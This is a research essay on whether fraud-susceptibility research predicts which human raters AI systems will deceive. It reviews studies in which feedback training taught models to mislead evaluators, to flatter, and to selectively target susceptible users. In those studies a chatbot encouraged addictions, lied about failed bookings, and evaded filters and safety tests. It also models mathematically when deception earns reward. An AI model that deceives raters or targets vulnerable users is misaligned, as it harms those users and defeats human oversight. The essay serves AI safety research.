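If the people who fall for scams are also the people who prefer a chatbot's wrong answers, developers could use fraud research to predict which raters a chatbot will deceive. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Some people are easier to deceive than others, and the difference lasts.
2. A person who is easy to deceive in one way is easy to deceive in others.
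3. Rating AI answers is one of the situations in which this difference shows.

Fraud research gives the first premise modest support. Perceived vulnerability predicted fraud up to four years later, but only weakly.

Even if all three premises are true on average, the prediction gets weaker at each step. Suppose scores on a scam questionnaire have a correlation of 0.5 with general susceptibility to deception, which in turn has a correlation of 0.5 with accepting wrong AI answers. If the questionnaire has no other connection with rating, its correlation with accepting wrong answers is the product of the two, 0.25. Assuming bell-shaped scores, using the questionnaire to guess which of two raters accepted more wrong AI answers would then be right about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If both correlations were 0.3, which is closer to what the fraud surveys found, the guess would be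 right about 53 times in 100.

### Whether the same people do badly on different tasks

*Untangling the Web of Deceit* (Sarno and Allan, 2026) provides the most direct support for the second premise. Sarno and Allan asked a representative sample of people to classify emails, text messages, news headlines, social media accounts and voicemails as deceptive or legitimate. People who struggled to tell the two apart in one category tended to struggle in the others. Cognitive reflection and digital literacy helped, though Sarno and Allan describe the improvement as modest. Participants who saw the five categories mixed together responded more slowly when they switched between them. Raters who move from a medical question to a piece of code may have the same difficulty.

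An earlier experiment at Clemson University gave 295 people 30 emails, 30 headlines and 30 voicemails. People who did well on one task again tended to do well on the others, but impulsivity was the only trait that predicted performance on all three.

In all these tasks, people sort items into real and fake, so a participant who rushes will do badly on every one. Some of what looks like general susceptibility may therefore be carelessness. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used less similar tasks. They reported in 2020 that people who found profundity in randomly generated sentences also rated false headlines as more accurate and were worse at telling them from true ones. They suggested that some people are too accepting of weak claims in general.

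The connection seems to weaken as the material becomes less similar. In *Framing digital inauthenticity*, Sarno, Solorio and colleagues (2026) compared phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away information, with AI-generated faces. Participants did worse on the faces, and the researchers suggest that a shared vulnerability may depend on similar content. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* concludes that no single ability to tell real from synthetic material covers both faces and voices.

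Phishing emails and chatbot answers are both text, which is a reason to expect susceptibility to carry over from one to the other. But a reader who knows nothing about a phishing email's subject can still spot it by a suspicious link or an odd sender address. The false answer about boiling lead out of water has no such clues, so a rater can catch it only by knowing some chemistry or looking it up.

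### Readiness to believe and the ability to tell

Research on lie detection suggests that people differ more in how readily they believe others than in how well they spot lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 247 samples of people judging strangers' truthfulness, and reported in 2008 that differences in ability were tiny after accounting for measurement error. They also found that how credible the liar seemed mattered more than anything about the person judging.

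Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021), in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation of Older (vs. Young)*, found a similar pattern when people watched the murderers' pleas described earlier. Participants recognised 66% of the honest pleas but only 49% of the lies, no better than chance. Older and younger adults did not differ reliably in how well they told lies from honest pleas, so a lack of skill cannot explain the older group's greater truth bias. The donations were hypothetical, and participants could not question the people making the pleas.

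If people who readily believe scams also readily believe AI answers, scam research may be more useful for predicting errors in thumbs-up ratings than in the paired comparisons used to train most reward models. This is because a rater comparing two answers has to choose one, even if they believe both.

Who looks susceptible can also change with the task, even when the deception stays the same. Older people are consistently more vulnerable when researchers send them simulated phishing emails without telling them, according to *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, but laboratory results conflict. In one experiment, where participants rated how suspicious each email was, older people were worse at telling phishing from safe emails. In another, where participants classified emails, older people detected more phishing. In a third, younger adults were more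 likely to give sensitive information to fake websites.

Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, attribute such conflicts to the lack of standard measures. Their 40-email test counts accepted phishing emails separately from rejected genuine ones, and participants also say whether they would keep each email, delete it or look into it further. Raters are more like these laboratory participants than like people who receive phishing emails unannounced, because raters know that their job is to judge.

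### Who believes false AI explanations

Several experiments have measured how people respond to AI explanations that support wrong answers. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. For false news headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32.

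Danry and colleagues found that cognitive reflection did not significantly change how far the wrong verdicts moved people, with or without an explanation. This is evidence against carry-over, because cognitive reflection is one of the few traits that helped people across Sarno and Allan's tasks. It is not decisive, because Danry and colleagues measured the trait with only three questions and could have missed a small effect.

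People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by a wrong verdict given without an explanation, but trust did not matter more when an explanation was added. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines more when a deceptive explanation came with them. The researchers suggest overconfidence as a reason, which would fit the finding that overconfidence about finance is a risk factor for fraud. But the researchers did not test knowledge objectively, so they could not tell overconfident participants from well-informed ones.

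Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used a task closer to a rater's work. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI system's answer and a short explanation, and asked them to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The table shows how much more participants trusted right answers than wrong ones, so a larger number means they were better at telling them apart.

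| Participants or questions | Trust in right answers minus trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0.14 |
| Aged 65 or over | 1.07 |
| Some college or less | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.56 |
| Master's degree | 0.59 |
| Strongest initial trust in AI | 1.17 |
| Easy questions | 1.29 |
| Hard questions | −0.20 |

The youngest participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while the oldest did so fairly well. The age pattern in scammers' records is the reverse. Education also made a difference to how well participants judged answers, though it offers little protection against scams.

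The two results may have the same cause. Fan and colleagues recruited partly from an American university, so many of the youngest participants may have been students who had not yet finished a degree. In these comparisons they also treated each person's 40 ratings as independent observations, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Fan and colleagues describe people with high initial trust in AI as among the most vulnerable, because they gave wrong answers higher scores than other participants did. But they gave right answers even higher scores, and they told right answers from wrong ones better than any other group in the table. A developer who removed them for trusting wrong answers too much could lose some of the better raters.

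The difficulty of the question mattered at least as much as who answered it. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They gave right and wrong answers almost the same score (4.59 and 4.53) when they said they had judged by the explanation, but scored them further apart (5.76 and 4.47) when they said they had used their own knowledge. A test of susceptibility to scams does not measure a rater's knowledge of biology or law, which may be what she needs most.

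Age had the opposite effect in a study of pictures. In *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images*, participants judged whether photographs of dental patients were real or AI-enhanced. Older people, and people who trusted AI answers more, were more likely to mistake the enhanced images for real ones. The results don't contradict each other, because spotting an altered photograph is a different skill from spotting a wrong answer, but a developer could not draw a general rule about age from them.

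### Who AI persuasion moves

In the largest recent experiments on AI persuasion, AI's advantage over human persuaders varied little with most personal characteristics. The experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI systems moved people's attitudes by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8.

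The researchers tested whether 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded changed AI's lead over humans. Only people's prior attitudes and their knowledge of the issue reliably did. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who started out less favourable to the position and 3.7 among those who started out more favourable, perhaps because the second group had less room to become more favourable. It was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups.

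But people may still differ substantially in how easily AI persuades them. Someone who agrees with whoever spoke last would change their views more than others with both AI and human persuaders, and AI's lead might stay the same. The experiment also measured opinions on policy, where a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake.

The fact-checking results bear more directly on deception. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If hardly anyone notices false claims in a fast, detailed conversation, there may be little difference between people for a scam questionnaire to predict. But an average like this could hide a few people who do notice.

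People may differ in what persuades them as well as in how easily they are persuaded. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on this. One experiment found that AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, while another found that personalisation had only small effects. If tailoring works, Ana and Ben could be equally susceptible but fall for different answers, and a single susceptibility score would not show the difference.

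### How rating differs from facing a scammer

A rater only has to form a belief, while a scam victim also has to act on it, usually by paying. The rater loses no money by being wrong and has little reason to be afraid. Some of what makes people pay scammers, such as the excitement and anger in the Stanford experiment, may have little to do with judging whether a claim is true. A person who pays a scammer because she is lonely or desperate may judge a chatbot's answer about tax law as well as anyone.

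In Fan and colleagues' experiment, neutral explanations generally earned more trust than flattering or emotional ones, and the two combinations that most increased trust in wrong answers both used citations or statistics. This style is closer to a scam that invents a government agency than to a romance scam. The preference for neutral explanations may not hold when users rate personal conversations, since users in OpenAI's trial liked the version of GPT‑4o that turned out to flatter people.

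Raters often see two answers side by side, which can expose an error that neither answer would reveal alone. The target of a scam rarely has an honest offer to compare it with. A scammer can also spend months winning someone's trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system has more opportunities for manipulation when it optimises over many interactions. A model has much less time to manipulate a rater who judges isolated answers.

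Raters also repeat the task hundreds of times, so they might improve with practice or get worse from boredom. Fan and colleagues found that trust fell by about 0.005 points with each question, or 0.2 points over the 40-question session, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The type of answer people had just seen made almost no difference to their trust in the next one. Forty questions are too few to predict the effect of a month of rating, but raters have little to learn from if they never find out which answers were wrong.

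### What rating and scams have in common

Many raters work under conditions that scammers try to create. Time limits and per-item pay discourage them from stopping to check. Long shifts like Katya's tire them. They often work alone, with nobody to point out a mistake, although the fraud surveys suggest that having other people around helps less than one might expect. The answers they judge are usually fluent and confident, whether right or wrong.

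Experiments show that some of these conditions impair judgment. In her doctoral thesis, Jones (2016) found that people could misjudge emails when hurried or when doing a verbal task at the same time. Taylor, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, and a co-author surveyed 122 undergraduates and found that those who spent longer looking at emails detected phishing better. Impulsivity, self-control and enjoyment of thinking did not correlate significantly with detection. Careful students might both take longer and do better, so the survey alone cannot show that extra time helps, but Jones's experiments make it more plausible.

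Fraud research is therefore a better guide to when raters will make mistakes than to which raters will make them. Judging emails in a hurry is close to what many raters do. Personal characteristics are less dependable predictors, because age, education and cognitive reflection each matter in some tasks and not in others, and the effect of age even reverses between tasks.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured both susceptibility to scams and accuracy in rating AI answers in the same people. The experiments above each test only part of the argument, so the conclusion that scam victims make worse raters is still a guess.

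To test this directly, researchers could start by sending several simulated scams over a few months to working raters who have agreed in advance to unannounced tests. They should mix in honest messages, which the Chicago experiment lacked. The same raters would then judge AI answers to questions with known solutions. Each rater would see some wrong answers as bare claims and others with a persuasive explanation. Her errors on the bare claims would reflect her knowledge and care, and any extra errors on the persuasive versions would reflect deception.

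A study could randomly assign raters to judge single answers or choose between pairs, with or without a time limit. If susceptibility to scams carries over mainly as a readiness to believe, scam-prone raters should do worse than other raters on single answers but not much worse on pairs.

The study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need about 190 people. For a correlation of 0.1 they need about 780. Imprecise measurements would also make a real connection look weaker, according to the formula

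observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scam test × reliability of rating test).

Reliability measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently a test ranks the same people. Someone's response to a single mock scam depends heavily on whether she was busy that day, so a test using one scam might have a reliability of only 0.3. If the rating test had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.15. The researchers would therefore need several mock scams, and a weak correlation from just one would not refute the carry-over argument.

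The most important comparison is between raters who are equally accurate when judging claims without explanations. If those who fell for more scams also lost more accuracy when wrong answers came with persuasive explanations, developers could learn something from raters' susceptibility to scams that they could not learn from a test of knowledge and care.

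## Feedback training when most raters share a weakness, and when only a few have it

Developers rarely know which of their raters are easily deceived, so they train on everyone's ratings together. If most raters make the same mistake, it can affect everything the model writes. If only a few make it, the other raters usually outvote them, unless the model can infer from a conversation that one of those few will rate it and respond differently.

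### Careful raters who got worse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to show with human raters that feedback training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

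In the reading task, the model was given a question about a long passage and two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Wen and colleagues trained it separately with two reward models. The "task-specific" one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. In the programming task, the model wrote solutions to difficult problems. Its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward had a 0.59 correlation with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two humans' verdicts.

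The 35 evaluators for the reading task were Upwork freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
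|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of outputs that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after training | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose own error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

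A few gullible evaluators could have produced these averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on outputs from before and after training. In each of the three setups, most people did worse on the later outputs, including nine of the ten programmers (last row of the table). If training had not changed how convincing the outputs were, only about half should have done worse.

Wen and colleagues had also screened out the most gullible evaluators before collecting the results in the table. They hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and gave each ten practice items. They then dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and programmers who cheated or were careless. The study doesn't compare stronger and weaker evaluators, so we can't tell whether some people lost much more accuracy than others.

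Readers used their full three minutes with both the original and the trained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so the evaluators were not putting in less effort. The trained model's outputs were harder to judge. On reading questions, the original model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory, while the trained model's were consistent and included invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators found its error easily because the program was more clearly structured.

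For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for being correct rather than looking correct. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the models learned to mislead people because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### Would ordinary training do the same?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that it was not. They found that the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have identified it because they saw no passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original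 training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, gave both models the full passage, and made other changes, including using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. In another run, they kept the newer model but withheld the missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original training. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result.

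Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they write in the LessWrong version of the critique that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

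Wen and colleagues reply there that many developers shorten texts in this way. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. This is reasonable to study, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentions it.

Because of the critique, Wen and colleagues' results are a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces misleading models. It weakens the human results less, and they still show that most careful raters judge less accurately when a model argues well for wrong answers, however the model learned to do so. The two experiments also suggest that the danger is greatest when the rater can't see the evidence. When the reward model could read the passage, the language model got more reward by answering correctly. A rater judging advice on tax law or protein chemistry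 may be in a similar position to the reward model that couldn't read it.

Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one flawed experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that feedback training raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. In a test based on a marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

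Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Mild training increases agreement if, among the answers the model gives before training, those that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than those that correct him. With stronger training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can have the same effect even if the average favours correction. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried.

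### How many susceptible raters it takes

Suppose a model can give either a deceptive or an honest answer, and its reward is the share of raters who press thumbs up. All susceptible raters approve of the deceptive answer and nobody else does. The honest answer gets approval from half of the susceptible raters and 80% of the others. If s is the share of raters who are susceptible, then

average reward for deception = s

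average reward for honesty = 0.5s + 0.8(1 − s) = 0.8 − 0.3s.

A model that can't tell raters apart does better by deceiving everyone, including raters who dislike being deceived, when s is greater than 0.8/1.3, or about 62%. Below that, it does better by being honest with everyone.

The threshold depends on how developers collect the verdicts. If raters choose between the two answers, each susceptible rater picks the deceptive one and everyone else picks the honest one, so the deceptive answer wins once s passes 50%. A paired choice doesn't record that the other raters prefer the honest answer by a wider margin (0.8 to 0) than susceptible raters prefer the deceptive one (1 to 0.5).

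Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this loss of information in 2023. They used "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's verdict but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved that ordinary preference learning then combines the verdicts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. They proposed reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Developers could see from a wide range that raters disagree, but not which raters were right.

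### What changes when the model can tell people apart

If the model can recognise susceptible people, it can treat them differently from everyone else. It gets a reward of 1 for deceiving a susceptible person and 0.5 for being honest with them. With anyone else, it gets 0 for deception and 0.8 for honesty. It therefore gets the most reward by deceiving only susceptible people, even if they are one person in a thousand.

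Developers usually restrain a model during feedback training by penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Let π0(y|x) be the original model's probability of giving answer y in conversation x, r(x,y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the new probabilities π(y|x) that give the best balance between reward and penalty. Shapira and colleagues give the solution, which can be written as

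π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities of all answers to a given x must add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this penalty strength.)

The share of susceptible people doesn't appear in this formula. If their conversations are 2% of the total, those conversations contribute 2% of the reward, and changing the model's behaviour in them incurs only 2% of the penalty. The best balance between reward and penalty in those conversations is therefore the same as if they were half of the total.

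The table shows the result when the original model deceives people 1% of the time and β is 0.1.

| Share of people who are susceptible | Deceptive answers to everyone, if the model can't tell people apart | Deceptive answers to susceptible people, if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 60% |
| 80% | 10% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

If the model can tell susceptible people from the others, it almost never deceives the others. When 2% of people are susceptible, the rate at which they receive deceptive answers rises from 1% to 60%, but the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%. A developer who monitored the overall rate would see almost no change. With half the penalty (β = 0.05), susceptible people would receive deceptive answers more than 99% of the time.

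The formula describes an ideal result that real training only approaches. The reward model has to learn what susceptible people approve of, and if they are rare, its training data may contain too few examples. Training also can't increase the probability of an answer that never occurs, so it can reinforce deception only if the original model already deceives people occasionally.

The conversation must also contain clues about who is susceptible. If both kinds of people write the same x, r(x,y) is an average over all of them, and the 62% threshold applies to the people who write x. When half of all people are susceptible, training favors deception if a clue is more than 1.6 times as common among them as among others. When only 2% are susceptible, the clue must be more than 78 times as common. A rare weakness is therefore harder to exploit than a common one, unless the clue is reliable.

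Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user who presses thumbs up, by contrast, has usually written half of the conversation and may have revealed a great deal about herself. The same is true of paid raters who hold their own conversations with the model.

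### Targeting two people in a hundred

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to target susceptible users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, it talked to users simulated by a second language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the model on both before the next round.

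They used four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft. In another, users asked for help with a booking and didn't see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, they asked whether to try something risky for the first time. In the fourth, they raised political questions in a way that revealed their own views.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged people's addictions and agreed with extreme political views. It left out the dangers of risky choices, which made users more likely to go ahead. When a booking failed, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In one sample conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery wanted to take medication from work and sell it. The model praised her plan and told her how to avoid being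 caught.

Not every user of a therapy chatbot is likely to reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart from background notes, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

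Such notes nearly give away which users to exploit, so the researchers also tried versions that didn't mention gullibility. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful.

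Other versions left out the notes. When the user's first message gave only subtle clues, the model struggled to use it to tell the groups apart but succeeded after a second exchange. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to rely entirely on how the user responded, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

In all these versions, half of the users were susceptible. The favourite colour identified them perfectly, so it should also work when only 2% are susceptible, given enough examples. The subtler clues might not, because the model would need to be much surer of its guess before deceiving a user raised its expected reward. Williams and colleagues also expect the 75% and 20% figures to change with the proportion of susceptible users. Their experiments therefore show that a model can target 2% of users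 when it has a strong clue, and that it can find susceptible users without one when they are common, but not that it can find a 2% minority from faint clues.

### Two remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into each round, using examples in which people had marked responses as better or worse. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the model did better on safety tests, so the added training could have given a developer false confidence.

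Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity can miss targeted behaviour. When 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests, which contained none of the clues that triggered its harmful replies.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point scale, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and steered users away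 from booking instead, which the filter detected less reliably.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward to penalize agreement with the user. They calculated the smallest penalty that would keep training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, a developer has to identify the prompts in which the user holds a false belief. This is hardest on questions where raters are also easiest to deceive.

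### Simulated users and real ones

The obvious objection to Williams and colleagues' experiments is that the researchers invented the weakness. They instructed a language model to play users who reward harmful advice, and their chatbot then learned to give it. Real people rate only a few replies, often for reasons unrelated to the advice, which would slow the learning. Some of the settings were also artificial, since the booking tool always failed and users who took a risk always enjoyed the result.

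Williams and colleagues answer that their conclusion holds if even a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. This fairly answers the claim that most people are more sensible, but it doesn't establish how large the minority is or how consistently those users reward bad advice. Feedback from real users gives some evidence on both points.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions they might regret. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of false beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The most common route to false beliefs was sycophantic validation, such as Claude confirming that someone was the victim of a conspiracy.

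They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had sent a message that the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it. One would expect this difference if people give low ratings when they notice a harm but high ratings when they are deceived without noticing.

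The data suggest that the rare users whom Williams and colleagues simulated do exist, and that their ratings reward what misleads them. But nobody offered these users an honest reply, so the data don't show that they would have rated one lower. People who enjoy long, personal conversations may simply give more thumbs up.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selected ones that the model scored highly. This didn't much change how often replies carried one of the three risks. The reward model seems not to have fully picked up users' preference for such replies, but it didn't counteract that preference either.

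Meta has trained a model directly on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart. Users did this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, then tested the models on randomly assigned users. The version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

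The chatbot's replies became more cheerful, and it said "bye" in 2.8% of them, up from 0.72%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so it had learned to end conversations, sometimes before the user had finished. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing requests.

The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues gave the reward model up to ten earlier turns of each conversation, so it could have learned which users respond to which kind of reply, but they didn't test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to exploit the habits of a small minority of real raters, but not that it targets or deceives them.

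The flattering GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was also trained partly on users' ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had no test specifically for sycophancy before the launch, and the results of its other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.

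OpenAI hasn't published results for different types of user, so we can't tell whether the model flattered some people more than others. The company recognised the problem within about two days of completing the release, which suggests the flattery was widespread. Flattery confined to 2% of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI also found that memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier chats, made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory gives a model the sort of personal detail that Williams and colleagues put in their background notes.

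Together, these studies make every step of the mechanism except the last plausible with real users. Some users reward replies that mislead them, and training on user feedback shifts a model toward the replies users reward. For the last step, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on real users' ratings and then compares how it treats susceptible people with how it treats everyone else.

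### When giving susceptible raters less weight helps

A developer who has identified the susceptible raters might give their verdicts less weight. This works as intended if the model can't tell raters apart. In the example above, suppose 80% of raters are susceptible and each of their verdicts counts a quarter as much as another rater's. They then supply half of the total weight, below the 62% at which deception starts to earn the model more reward than honesty.

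It doesn't work if the model can recognise susceptible people and only they rate their own conversations. Suppose n susceptible and m reliable raters judge answers in the same kind of conversation, and each susceptible verdict has weight w while each reliable one has weight 1. Deception earns more than honesty when

0.5 · w · n > 0.8 · m.

If no reliable rater judges these conversations, m is zero, and deception is rewarded more than honesty at any weight w above zero. Lowering w reduces the influence of the deceived verdicts on the total, but these conversations have no better verdicts to count instead. The model would still learn that deceptive answers score 1 there and honest ones 0.5.

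Even a few reliable verdicts on the same conversations make a large difference. If all verdicts count equally, it takes at least five from reliable raters for every eight from susceptible ones to stop training from rewarding deception. If susceptible raters' verdicts count for a tenth as much, one reliable verdict for every 16 of theirs is enough. No weighting formula can work unless reliable raters also see the conversations that susceptible people have.

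The developer could instead discard all of the susceptible users' ratings. The reward model would then have to score answers to these users based on its training on other people's conversations. That might work well if a good reply to one person is usually a good reply to another. But it might fail with someone in a crisis or experiencing a delusion, whose conversations may be unlike any that a reliable rater has judged.

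Unless the developer removed the details that identify a susceptible user, reliable raters would need to read the conversation with the same personal information the model had. Without that information, they would be judging replies to a different input. Many of these conversations are about illness, debt or a failing marriage, and the users may not want strangers to read them.

The raters also have to reliably detect the particular kind of deception involved. Williams and colleagues' filter stood in for a reliable rater who reads every conversation, and the model learned the kinds of manipulation that the filter missed. In the booking setting, a careful person who saw only the chat would have believed the false confirmation too, because the failed booking was visible only to the chatbot.

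## Debate before a judge who can be misled

Debate would have given the booking chatbot an opponent with a reason to point out that the booking had failed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story against an equally capable opponent, who needs to find only one part that fails. If the premise holds, AI systems trained to win debates will learn to be honest, and the judge does not have to be an expert.

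A mathematical result supports this hope. According to *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a judge who can make only quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. But the result assumes that the judge makes the last check correctly.

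Irving and his co-authors doubted that people would always judge debates correctly. If one AI debater, Alice, opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, her opponent Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his best argument may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They also expected skilled debaters to exploit a judge's false beliefs.

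Pointing out a flaw in an argument helps only if the judge can recognise it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debates in which their best AI judge had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge itself had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw, but the judge made no use of it.

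*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also considers debaters who use bribes or threats instead of arguments. These can work even if the debater has no way to follow through, as long as the judge believes them. Callers who pretend to be tax officials also rely on being believed.

### Steering the judge towards her own mistakes

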